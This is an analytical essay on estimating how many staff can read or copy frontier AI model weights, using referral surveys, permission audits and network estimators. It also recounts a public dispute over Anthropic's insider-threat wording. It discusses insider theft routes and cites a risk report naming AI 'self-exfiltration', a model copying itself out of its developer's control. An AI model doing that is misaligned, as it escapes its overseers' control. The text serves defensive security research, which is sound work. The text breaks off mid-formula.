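# Estimating how many people can access frontier model weights from an anonymous referral survey of staff

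## The people to be counted and the survey method

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and a developer that does not publish their weights has good reason to guard them. Some of the developer's staff still need to read the weights to do their work, and people at partner firms, such as a cloud provider that stores copies, may also be able to read them. Nobody outside the company has a list of these people, and the company itself may not have a complete one.

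Public health researchers face the same problem with people who inject drugs, who also appear on no list. Since the 1990s, researchers have reached them with respondent-driven sampling (RDS), a survey in which each participant recruits a few others from the same group. Some statistical methods can estimate the group's size from such a survey. Researchers might use the same methods to estimate roughly how many people can read or copy an AI company's model weights from an anonymous survey of its staff. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the methods' assumptions, several of which fit a company's staff poorly.

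### Model weights and who can copy them

A company that sells the use of a model over the internet can watch requests, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous tasks. Someone with a copy of the model can escape these controls. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the US research organisation RAND, explains why in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The company cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's machines, and a little further training removes the refusals.

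The thief also avoids nearly all of the cost. RAND's report on securing weights (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A leak also cannot be reversed. The weights of Meta's Llama model remained in circulation after they leaked in 2023, although Nevo does not rate that as a major security failure, since Meta was already giving them to almost anyone who asked.

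An access roster is a complete, current list of everyone with weight access, meaning the ability to read or copy the weights. RAND's report sets out five levels of security and comes close to recommending such a roster from the second level up. At that level, the security team should track which individuals, devices, services and roles can reach which resources, and withdraw permissions that people no longer need. The company should also prevent or regularly search for possible untracked copies, such as one made when a researcher moves the weights to a separate server to work on them.

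Because of that possibility, "access" needs a qualifier. A list drawn from the permission system covers authorised access. It leaves out an engineer who has no permission but whose account can reach the stray server (technically possible access), and a technician who can take a disk out of a rack (physical access). From here on, an insider is anyone employed by the developer or a partner who has weight access under whichever of these definitions is in use. The definitions can give very different totals for the same company.

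### What the number of insiders changes

Nevo argues for giving few people access to the weights because the chance of a leak rises with their number. Suppose the head of a frontier laboratory authorises 50 people to read the full weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo rounds it to 37%), so the chance of at least one leak is nearly two in three. Nevo thinks no chief executive could assemble a group that trustworthy. The chance that nobody leaks is 82% with 10 people and under 2% with 200.

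He calls the estimate "somewhat simplistic", and it does depend heavily on the 98%, which is a judgement made for illustration. Nobody has measured this figure, and it has no stated time period. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for people with a 99.9% chance of not leaking.

| People with authorised access | Chance of at least one leak, each person 98% safe | Chance of at least one leak, each person 99.9% safe |
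|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 25 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

How accurate the headcount needs to be differs between the two columns. When each person is very safe, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people, so a headcount that is off by a factor of two puts the risk estimate off by about a factor of two. When each person is 98% safe, going from 25 to 100 people raises the risk a lot, but going from 200 to 400 barely changes it, because a leak is already close to certain at 200.

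Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if the people are independent, meaning that knowing one person would leak doesn't change the probability that another would. Nevo does not state this assumption, and his account of how insiders turn gives some reason to doubt it. He says intelligence services rarely just offer cash for a betrayal. They build a story around something the target already believes, such as that AI should be open to everyone or that its development should slow down, or they start with a harmless favour and later use it for blackmail. Colleagues who share a belief could be persuaded by the same story. If leaks cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is lower than in the table. In the extreme case, where either all 50 people would leak or none would, the chance is 2% regardless of the size of the group.

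That extreme is not realistic, and more people with access still means more people to approach. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed on how many people should have authorised access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. Outsiders can hardly join this debate without some idea of the current number.

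### How respondent-driven sampling works

An ordinary survey starts from a sampling frame, a list from which the researcher draws names at random. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, called a population hidden when it has no such frame and when admitting membership could be threatening. He devised respondent-driven sampling (RDS) for these populations, and researchers have since used it mostly to study people at high risk of HIV. Salganik and Heckathorn, in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, add the homeless and artists as candidates for the method.

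Insiders at an AI company meet the first condition, at least for anyone without the roster. They meet the second in a weaker form, because having access to the weights is neither illegal nor shameful. But admitting to it gives others a reason to bribe or blackmail them, and their employer may forbid them to say so.

*Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Gile, Beaudry and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The researchers pick two to ten seeds, members of the population whom they can already reach, and try to choose people who differ from one another as much as possible. They interview each seed and hand over a few uniquely numbered coupons, typically three, to pass to other members. Anyone who turns up with a coupon gives an interview and gets three more to pass on. The coupon numbers let the researchers reconstruct who recruited whom. The seeds' recruits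 form the first wave, their recruits the second, and so on until the sample is large enough. Participants receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit.

Wirtz, Mehta and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Respondent Driven Sampling Estimators to Determine HIV Prevalence*, used a referral survey to study men who have sex with men in Moscow. They started with 14 seeds, gave each seed four coupons, and gave each later participant three. Between October 2010 and April 2013 they handed out 3,997 coupons, and 1,429 people came, a return of 36%. At that rate, three coupons bring in slightly more than one new person on average, about the minimum needed to keep a chain going. Eight of the seeds' chains ended before a fifth wave. One seed's chain ran for 31 waves and supplied 74% of the sample.

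Gile and colleagues explain why researchers prefer this to older "snowball" designs, in which each participant leads to all of their contacts. Each person has only a few coupons, so a sample of a given size reaches further from the seeds. Participants also do the recruiting themselves, so they never have to give the researchers a list of names, which is the more attractive advantage for a company's staff.

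Interviewers must establish that each participant belongs to the population. In a study of drug injection, they can ask to see needle marks. Staff with access to model weights cannot safely prove that they can copy them, because a demonstration would itself be a security incident. Interviewers would probably have to take people at their word or ask about details of the work that only an insider would know.

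Interviewers must also ask for the participant's degree, which is the number of other members the participant knows. Wirtz and colleagues asked participants how many adult men who have sex with men and live in the Moscow region they knew personally, and then how many of those men they had seen in the last six months. Similarly, a developer might ask respondents how many people they know who have authorised access to a named model's weights, and how many of those people they have worked with in the last six months.

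Degree matters because coupons reach people with many contacts more easily than isolated people. The size of this effect can be calculated exactly in a simplified case where ties are mutual and each recruiter passes one coupon to a randomly chosen contact. Suppose that at some step person *i* holds the coupon with probability *c* × *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is that person's degree and *c* is a constant. The coupon then crosses any one of that person's ties with probability *c* × *dᵢ* × (1/*dᵢ*) = *c*, which is the same for every tie in the network. A person with *dⱼ* ties therefore receives it with probability *c* × *dⱼ*, so the probability of holding the coupon is still proportional to degree at the next step. Someone with 20 contacts is twice as likely to hold it as someone with 10.

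The standard correction weights each participant by one divided by their degree, the number of other insiders they know. In an invented sample of 60 insiders, 40 are researchers who each know 20 other insiders, and 20 are infrastructure engineers who each know five. Researchers make up two thirds of the sample, but their weights add up to 40/20 = 2, while the engineers' weights add up to 20/5 = 4. The estimated share of researchers among all insiders is therefore 2/(2 + 4), or one third. This correction relies entirely on participants' own reports of their degree.

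Real surveys break most of the assumptions because chains branch, people choose whom to recruit, and nobody takes part twice. Barring people from taking part twice does little harm when the sample is a small part of the population, and Gile and colleagues cite work that found very little bias with samples of up to 20%. A survey of weight access would easily exceed that share. If a company had 200 insiders and 100 took part, popular and isolated people would have more similar chances of being in the sample, and weighting by degree would correct too much.

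### From a proportion to a count

An RDS study usually estimates a proportion, such as the share of a city's drug users who have HIV. A total is harder to estimate, as the algebra above shows. If each person's chance of entering the sample is a constant *a* times their degree, then a proportion is one weighted sum divided by another, and *a* cancels. A total is the sum of 1/(*a* × *dᵢ*) over the sample, so it depends on *a*, which is unknown. The 60 insiders in the example could have given exactly the same answers whether the population was 300 or 3,000. Some estimators infer *a* from a single sample, using further information about who knows whom or the order in which people arrive. The older method is to take two samples.

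Biologists count fish like this. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time. In symbols, the formula, which bears the names of Lincoln and Petersen, is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples and *m* is the number of individuals in both. Suppose that one survey reaches 60 insiders and a second one 50, and that 15 people took part in both. Then 15 of the 50, or 30%, had been in the first survey, so the 60 should be about 30% of all insiders, and the estimate is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Small overlaps make it jumpy. Had 10 people been in both, it would have been 300. An anonymous survey also has to recognise a returning participant without knowing who it is, which calls for some kind of code in place of a name.

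The second sample can be a known count rather than a survey. Gile and colleagues give the example of a needle exchange that has served 1,000 people. If an RDS study estimates that 25% of the city's drug users go there, the city has about 4,000 drug users. Other studies hand out a known number of distinctive objects, such as key rings, and then ask RDS participants whether they received one. At a developer, the known count might be attendance at a training course for staff with authorised access, if the company would disclose it.

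All of these depend on the two samples being independent, meaning that being in one must not make a person more or less likely to be in the other. Gile and colleagues give the example of slow fish. If the same slow swimmers end up in both nets, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A similar problem arises in a company when some insiders are unwilling to answer. Suppose there are 200 insiders, but only 100 of them would ever answer questions about weight access. Two surveys that reach 60 and 50 of those 100 will have about 30 people in common, and the formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The estimate would leave out the half of the insiders who keep quiet, even though the calculation would look sound.

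### Teams and reluctance

Two features of a developer's workforce make both recruiting and counting harder. The first is that people work in teams, which leads to clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another. Clustering is separate from degree. Suppose two insiders each know nine others, so both report a degree of nine. The first insider's contacts are the rest of a ten-person team, so all 36 pairs among them know each other. The second insider's contacts are scattered through the company, and perhaps no two of them know each other. If each member of the team also has one contact outside it, a coupon passed at random leaves the team one time in ten, so a chain can recruit most of the team before it reaches anyone else.

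Gile and colleagues call severe cases bottlenecks and describe one among sex workers in China, whose trade is divided into tiers according to where they meet clients. Referral chains tended to stay in the tier where they began. The suggested remedy was to study each tier separately, which works only if the researchers know what the tiers are. Another proposal is to ask participants to give their coupons to people who do not know each other. That spreads the sample, but it is unclear how it affects the survey weights. Bottlenecks can also bias a count based on the overlap between two samples. The count is too low if both samples' seeds come from the same few teams, because the samples overlap too much, and too high if the seeds come from different teams, because they overlap too little.

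The second is that insiders may not want to take part or to report one another, and a well-run company will have told them not to. RAND's third security level includes training staff to notice when someone is approaching them and to report anything suspicious. A coupon that offers money to people who can copy the weights, and more money for recruiting others who can, looks much like the approaches described in such training. The employer's open support would help, but it might also make staff wonder how anonymous their answers are.

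Participants who recruit with coupons don't have to name anyone, but they still have to report how many insiders they know, and some size estimators need a description of each one. Such reports are incomplete even when the subject is harmless. In a study of male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages, cited by Gile and colleagues, participants listed their contacts and then recruited, and only 30% of the people they recruited had been on their lists. If everyone leaves out the same share of their contacts, the degree weights keep their ratios and an estimated proportion does not change. If the members of one team report a smaller share of their contacts than everyone else, their weights are too high and the team looks larger than it is.

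## What documents and public statements say about the number

A referral survey must define weight access before respondents can count the colleagues they know who have it. Public estimates of how many people have access at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, range from about 50 to about 3,000. Both figures come from the same critic, who was comparing two readings of one definition.

### Kinds of access

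The strictest definition is authorised full read access, which covers people the company allows to read the complete weights with any code they choose, so they can usually copy them. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo says that model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need some kind of access.

They could do much of their work through a restricted interface, meaning software that controls how they use the weights file. Nevo describes three versions. In the first, the server that holds the weights runs only a fixed set of programs approved by security staff. In the second, researchers can run any code on a server that limits its output, perhaps to 100 bits per second. The third is for work that involves reading large parts of the weights, which researchers do in a secured room with an isolated network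 and no way to take the data out.

People with restricted access need a separate count because the output limit makes copying the weights very slow. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. At 100 bits per second, copying one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years. Models often work reasonably well with their weights compressed to a quarter of the size, which would cut the time to about 630 years. Two hundred people pooling their output would still need about three years to copy the compressed weights. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

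The total is different again if it includes everyone who can request temporary access. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and the plan is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would instead get temporary access, with only the permissions the task needs, after justifying the request and getting a colleague's approval. Under such a system, a company might have 10 people with access on a given day, 60 who had it at some point in the past three months, and 300 who could request it. A survey question that doesn't specify a period could get answers about any of the three groups.

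Administrators who run the storage system or manage its permissions may not be allowed to read the weights, but they can often grant themselves that right or change the software that enforces it. This is technically possible access, and the people who have it may not think of themselves as having weight access. Counting physical access adds the technicians and managers who can reach the machines in a cloud provider's data centre. How many of them could get usable weights out depends on encryption and on how the hardware handles tampering.

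AI agents, models that carry out tasks with their own credentials, complicate the count further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes plans to log all critical AI development activity and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control, among eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe. A count of people excludes agents, but it should include anyone who can direct an agent that has permission to read the weights, since that person may be able to have the agent copy them.

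### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 14 May 2025. That version tied security requirements to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

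A footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for insiders who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Before the May revision, which Anthropic described as minor, the explicit exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

In November 2025 Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that cloud companies could break through this protection. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so copies of the weights were probably in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of the three could order a corporate espionage team to take them. Habryka thought that a competent team, with practically unlimited physical access to the machines, could extract the weights without much difficulty.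 Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would resist, so Habryka concluded that it was probably in breach of its policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. He could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with the support of its top executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May revision had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

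Holden Karnofsky, also replying from Anthropic's side, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve a theft. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

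They disagreed mainly over who counts as an insider. Habryka and everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he thought supported a broader reading, based on authorised access instead of employment. He also thought people with authorised access formed a natural category, because they are hard to defend against and the company has its own reasons to keep their number small and vet them.

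Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He did not show a calculation for either figure. The larger one depended on counting partner staff who could reach the machines, physically or through an account. He pointed out that Anthropic's footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is easier to have than access to the weights themselves.

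Karnofsky replied that he meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had it. He expected fewer people to have access at partners than at Anthropic. The total would then be less than twice the number at Anthropic, so if the figure of 50 to 100 is right for Anthropic's staff, the total would be under 200. He said he was not sure why the footnote referred to systems, even after asking colleagues.

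This answer brought back the original objection. If a data centre manager without authorised access is not a sophisticated insider, the exclusion does not apply and Anthropic's commitment covers theft by that manager. Karnofsky agreed that the commitment covered such people. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

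Another commenter defended the cloud providers, arguing that being able to enter a server room does not give someone access to the data on the servers. Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, has no mechanism that lets any Amazon employee, whatever their privileges, read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

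Habryka countered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and said most of those measures were not yet standard practice. Nevo's interview gives this some support. In 2024 the only graphics processor with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip uses it, was Nvidia's H100, and its designers had left physical attacks out of its threat model. This evidence covers only one chip at one time, and doesn't establish how many people at a cloud company could carry out an attack.

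By the end, Habryka was estimating the size of a smaller group, the people with both the opportunity and a motive to obtain Anthropic's weights. He thought there were hundreds of them, but added in a footnote that there might be only tens, because he did not know whom Anthropic counted as authorised at its partners.

Habryka had the stronger case on the wording, since permission to read a file is different from access to the machine that processes it. His figure of 2,000 to 3,000 is weaker, because it assumes that everyone who can reach the machines has the kind of access that matters. Two people who knew the policy well read one sentence of it in ways that might imply counts differing by a factor of 20 or more, so people answering a questionnaire that borrowed the company's wording would be describing different populations.

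Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major compute providers. Failing that, he wanted Anthropic to replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version, and that the dispute had made him doubt that the policy should include so much specific detail. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, Karnofsky advocated the change from specific commitments to aspirational goals.

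The main text of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not use the term "sophisticated insider". For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not do much to cause a catastrophe. Its examples of people to restrict go as high as the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees. Anthropic treats this as a recommendation it cannot commit to following alone. The new wording avoids the old ambiguity about partners' staff, but a survey could not use it to define who has weight access.

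### Figures from interviews and company documents

Nevo's remark to Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024 is the most direct public statement about numbers. He said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the developers he thought took security most seriously, and that this was far too many. He accepted that these companies needed hundreds of people to have some kind of access. He did not name a company or say how many of the hundreds could read the full weights, so some may have had only restricted access.

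The background to his remark was RAND's study, for which he and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight who worked in information security. Six came from national security agencies, six from the security industry and two from the field of insider threats. The other four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Together they knew enough to give a rough idea of the numbers, but the study was meant to recommend security measures, not to count the people with access.

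The experts largely agreed on what the two lowest of RAND's five security levels should include but disagreed more about the higher ones. They were particularly divided over whether to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. RAND suggested that restricted interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because staff could keep working with a model without being able to copy it. A developer that followed this advice could report far fewer people with full read access even though the same number still used the weights.

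The estimates so far are hard to compare, as the table shows.

| Whom the estimate covers | Estimate | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to weights at each of the most careful developers | Hundreds | Rodriguez and Harris, interview with Nevo, 2024 |
| Sophisticated insiders at Anthropic, on the narrow reading | 50–100 | Habryka, 2025 |
| The same, with partner staff who can reach the machines | 2,000–3,000 | Habryka, 2025 |
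| People with opportunity and motive to obtain Anthropic's weights | Hundreds, perhaps tens | Habryka, 2025 |

The narrow reading should give a high count of Anthropic's staff, because it includes everyone who can request temporary access. Yet 50 to 100 is lower than Nevo's estimate of hundreds. Anthropic may have cut access between 2024 and 2025, Nevo may have been thinking of other companies, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Another participant in the forum thread said the exclusion might apply to a large fraction of Anthropic's technical employees, in which case 50 to 100 would be much too low. They added that criminal groups often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so a large excluded group would also weaken the protection against outsiders.

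No developer appears to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about two pages on model weight security, divided into an overview and notable controls. Its second risk report, published in August, has 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. That figure is the size of the reports' audience and does not show how many people have access to the weights.

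### What regulators ask companies to record

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes close to requiring a roster of people with access. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which concerns the most capable models, signatories should keep an internal register of the devices and locations that store weights they have not released publicly. They should explicitly authorise the people and software that need access to those weights, and audit the authorisations at least every six months. They should also limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. Signatories may use other, equally effective measures instead.

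A company that followed these steps would have a dated list of authorised people, and could probably divide it by full and restricted access. The Code does not require the company to publish the total. The register of locations would also help the company find old copies, although it can list only those the company knows about.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require them to say how many people have access. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found 100 people with unauthorised access would not have to report it on that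 basis alone.

Two confidential channels could let a company disclose how many people can access its model weights without publishing the number. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Anthropic has committed to giving external reviewers a nearly unredacted version of its risk report once it has a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish their opinion but must keep confidential details private. Neither arrangement specifically requires this number, but a regulator or reviewer could ask for it.

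Employees are less free to disclose the figure. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It does not protect answering a researcher's survey, so an employee who takes part without the company's permission would have to rely on the survey's anonymity.

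### Permission audits as an alternative

A company that wants a roster would normally start from its permission system, but even there, working out who has access takes some effort. Suppose the folder containing the weights has a permission list with one entry, a group for training infrastructure with 25 members. That group contains another group of 40 on-call engineers, who inherit its permissions. Ten administrators of the cloud account can read everything in it, although the folder's list does not include them. A program that schedules computing jobs can also read the weights, and 150 researchers can submit code to it.

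If nobody belongs to two of these groups, 225 people can reach the weights in this invented company. A roster copied from the group's direct membership would have 25 names. The on-call engineers and administrators have inherited permissions. The researchers act through a program's permission and may not appear in a search for human users. The total also changes when someone edits a group for unrelated reasons. An engineer who moves to another team but stays on the on-call rota keeps access to the weights, possibly without knowing it.

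Even an intelligence agency can lose track of how many people have special access to its systems. After Edward Snowden took classified files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency set out to reduce its number of privileged users, people with wider powers over its systems than ordinary staff. The US Defense Department's Inspector General reviewed the effort in 2016, in *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, and found that the NSA could not document how many privileged users it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet in which it had kept the count by hand.

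Without a reliable starting figure, the NSA could not show how far it had cut access. The case is relevant to AI companies because the NSA lacked that figure despite having strong reasons to know it and complete authority over its own systems. A developer today might do better, because modern cloud services can list permissions automatically and a young company has fewer old systems to search.

A full audit traces every group, role and program that can reach the weights to the people behind it. For the systems it covers, it produces a list of names at a known date, with no sampling error. It does not depend on staff being willing to answer questions or knowing which colleagues have access. Auditors can repeat it every month to see who has joined or left the list, whereas two small referral surveys might differ by dozens of people through chance alone.

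Logs record who has used their access. If 225 people have permission and only 60 have read the weights in the past 90 days, the company can ask the other 165 whether they still need access. Logs can also reveal mistakes in the roster, for example by showing a name the audit missed. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included manual and automated monitoring of access to weights, as well as decoys, such as fake model weights, to catch intruders. A survey respondent who reports an unprotected copy of the weights may therefore have found a decoy.

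These records still depend on what the company has thought to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors had access only to the models' answers, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the case shows that people can have working access for weeks without the company noticing.

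A developer can audit its own accounts, but it has to rely on its cloud provider for records of who entered a data centre or serviced a machine. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or direct access to tamper-proof entry logs. Without them, a developer's list of people with physical access would depend partly on the provider's records.

A survey can occasionally find what an audit misses, such as a forgotten copy that several engineers know about or a password that a team shares. If the company is willing to do an audit, a survey is a poor substitute, because a complete list of the people with access is better than an estimate of how many there are. A survey would mainly be useful to outsiders who cannot get the list or who want to check a total the company has given them.

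A company could also make a survey more useful by disclosing one figure from its logs. Suppose it states that 60 people read the weights in the past 90 days, and 30% of the insiders in a referral survey, after weighting, report having done so. The known-count method then gives 60/0.3, or 200 insiders. This would work only if the company and the respondents defined reading the weights the same way, and if people who had read them were as likely as other insiders to take part and to answer honestly.

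## How one referral sample yields a population size

The Lincoln–Petersen formula needs two samples, but one referral survey can supply both if it also asks respondents about the insiders they know. Some of those colleagues will be respondents themselves, and how often this happens indicates how much of the population the survey has reached. Khan, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *One-step estimation of networked population size*, used this idea to derive three estimators. Their n1 is for a random sample, n2 for a referral sample, and n3 for a referral sample from a network with clustering. (The *n*₁ and *n*₂ in the Lincoln–Petersen formula were sample sizes and are unrelated to these.)

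The derivations are easiest to follow for surveys in which the researchers know who everyone is, but there are versions for surveys that replace names with codes.

### n1, for a random sample

Suppose researchers interview 50 insiders chosen at random from the 200 at a company, and each knows 12 other insiders, so together they report 600 ties. A free end is a reported tie to another insider that was not used for recruitment. Nobody recruits anyone in a random sample, so all 600 ties are free ends. A match is a free end that points to someone who is also in the sample. Each reported contact has a 49 in 199 chance of being one of the other respondents, so the researchers should find about 148 matches.

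The researchers don't know that there are 200 insiders, but they can see that 148 of the 600 reported colleagues, or 24.7%, are in their sample. If the sample also contains 24.7% of all insiders, the total is 50/0.247, or about 203. In general,

n1 = |S| × *R* / *M*

where |S| is the number of respondents, *R* the number of free ends and *M* the number of matches. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula with the respondents as the first catch and the colleagues they report as the second.

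The two catches are not independent, because everyone in the second is a contact of someone in the first. Khan and colleagues point out that this is not a problem when the respondents are a random sample. Random selection does not depend on who knows whom, so a respondent's contacts are no more likely than other insiders to be in the sample.

The estimate of 203 is three people too high because nobody is their own contact, which creates a real but small bias. Chen, Karbasi and Crawford (2016) prove in *Estimating the Size of a Large Network and its Communities* that, in large enough samples, n1 overestimates the true size *N* on average by at least about *N*/|S| − 1, which here is 200/50 − 1 = 3.

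Their proof also covers networks made up of communities. One test simulated 850 people in two communities. At the most clustered setting, two people in the same community had a 93% or 71% chance of knowing each other, depending on the community, and two people in different communities had a 20% chance. The communities made little difference to n1. People in these simulations knew about half of everyone else, far more than most insiders would, but the reason for the result also applies to sparser networks. Clustering has little effect on n1 when the sample is random, but it becomes a serious problem when respondents recruit along the same ties that the researchers are counting.

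### n2, for a referral sample

A referral sample distorts n1 in two ways. The simpler problem is that a recruiter and a recruit know each other and are both in the sample, so the tie between them always produces matches and provides no information about the size of the population. Everyone except the seeds has one recruiter, so a sample with *D* seeds contains |S| − *D* recruitment ties. Each has two ends, one reported by the recruiter and one by the recruit, so the researchers drop 2 × (|S| − *D*) ends. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (Khan, Lee and Dombrowski, 2017) presents an earlier version of the method, which excludes these ends by asking respondents to report only colleagues who neither recruited them nor were recruited by them.

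The other problem is that the well-connected people whom coupons favour also turn up more often among other respondents' contacts. To see the effect, picture every insider holding one end of each of their ties. If the population has *N* members with an average degree of *d*, it has *N* × *d* ends in total. Now suppose that the ties join ends at random. A free end reported by a respondent then leads to another respondent with a probability of about *R*/(*N* × *d*), the share of all ends that are respondents' free ends. With *R* free ends to follow, the expected number of matches is *R*²/(*N* × *d*), and rearranging gives

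*N* = *R*² / (*M* × *d*)

The survey supplies *R* and *M*, but *d* is the average degree of the whole population, which the sample average overestimates. Khan and colleagues instead estimate *d* with the harmonic mean of the respondents' degrees, which is the number of respondents divided by the sum of 1/degree.

The harmonic mean applies the same 1/degree weights as the standard correction for proportions. If three quarters of the insiders know six others and one quarter know 18, the average is nine. If coupons reach people in proportion to their degree, the two groups supply equal numbers of respondents. The ordinary mean in the sample is then 12, but the harmonic mean is 2/(1/6 + 1/18) = 9, which matches the population average.

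One more substitution gives the published formula. On average, a respondent has roughly one end fewer to report than their degree, because of the tie to their recruiter. Replacing one of the two *R*s with |S| × (mean degree − 1) gives

n2 = (mean degree − 1) / (harmonic mean degree) × |S| × *R* / *M*

### An example with 60 respondents

Take 60 respondents from five seeds, half of whom know six other insiders and half 18. The mean degree is 12 and the harmonic mean nine. The respondents have 720 ties to report. Of the 60, 55 were recruited by someone else, so the researchers drop 110 ends and are left with 610 free ends. If 200 of these are matches, then

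n2 = 11/9 × 60 × 610 / 200 ≈ 224

The n1 formula would have given a lower estimate, 183, from the same data because it doesn't account for how well-connected people find one another. Keeping the recruitment ties would have raised the share of matching ends from 33% to 43% and lowered the estimate further.

Subtracting one from the mean degree is a rough correction. Recruitment uses up nearly two ends per respondent, because the recruiter and the recruit each lose one. Counting both, and removing the same 110 ends from the population's total, gives (610²/200 + 110)/9, or about 219. The published formula omits both adjustments, but the resulting errors nearly cancel here. They cancel less well when people know few others and the sample is a small part of the population.

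If two respondents know each other, each reports the other, so the 200 matched ends are only 100 distinct ties, and the sampling error is larger than it would be for 200 separate ties. Even if the 100 ties were independent, their count would typically vary by about √100 = 10, or 10%. Within two such errors either way, the same population could easily have produced 80 to 120 ties, and so an estimate of 186 to 280. Chains tend to recruit several members of a team, so ties within teams are not independent and the real margin is wider.

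Teams also shift the estimate itself. If ties within teams double the matches to 400, n2 falls to 112. The researchers couldn't detect this error from the total number of matches, because they would also expect 400 matches among 610 free ends at a company with about 112 insiders and no teams.

### n3, for networks with clustering

Most of the surplus matches that teams produce are between people in the same chain. Khan and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on online networks, where some programs estimate a network's size by following links at random and noting when they return to the same place. Those estimates improve if the programs count a return only when the two visits are far apart along the path. Similarly, n3 counts only cross-seed matches, those between two people recruited through chains from different seeds.

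For each seed *s*, let *Rₛ* be the free ends reported in its chain and *Xₛ* the number of these that point to respondents in other chains. Let *Oₛ* be the number of respondents in those other chains and *aₛ* their mean degree. With *h* as the harmonic mean degree of the whole sample, the estimator is

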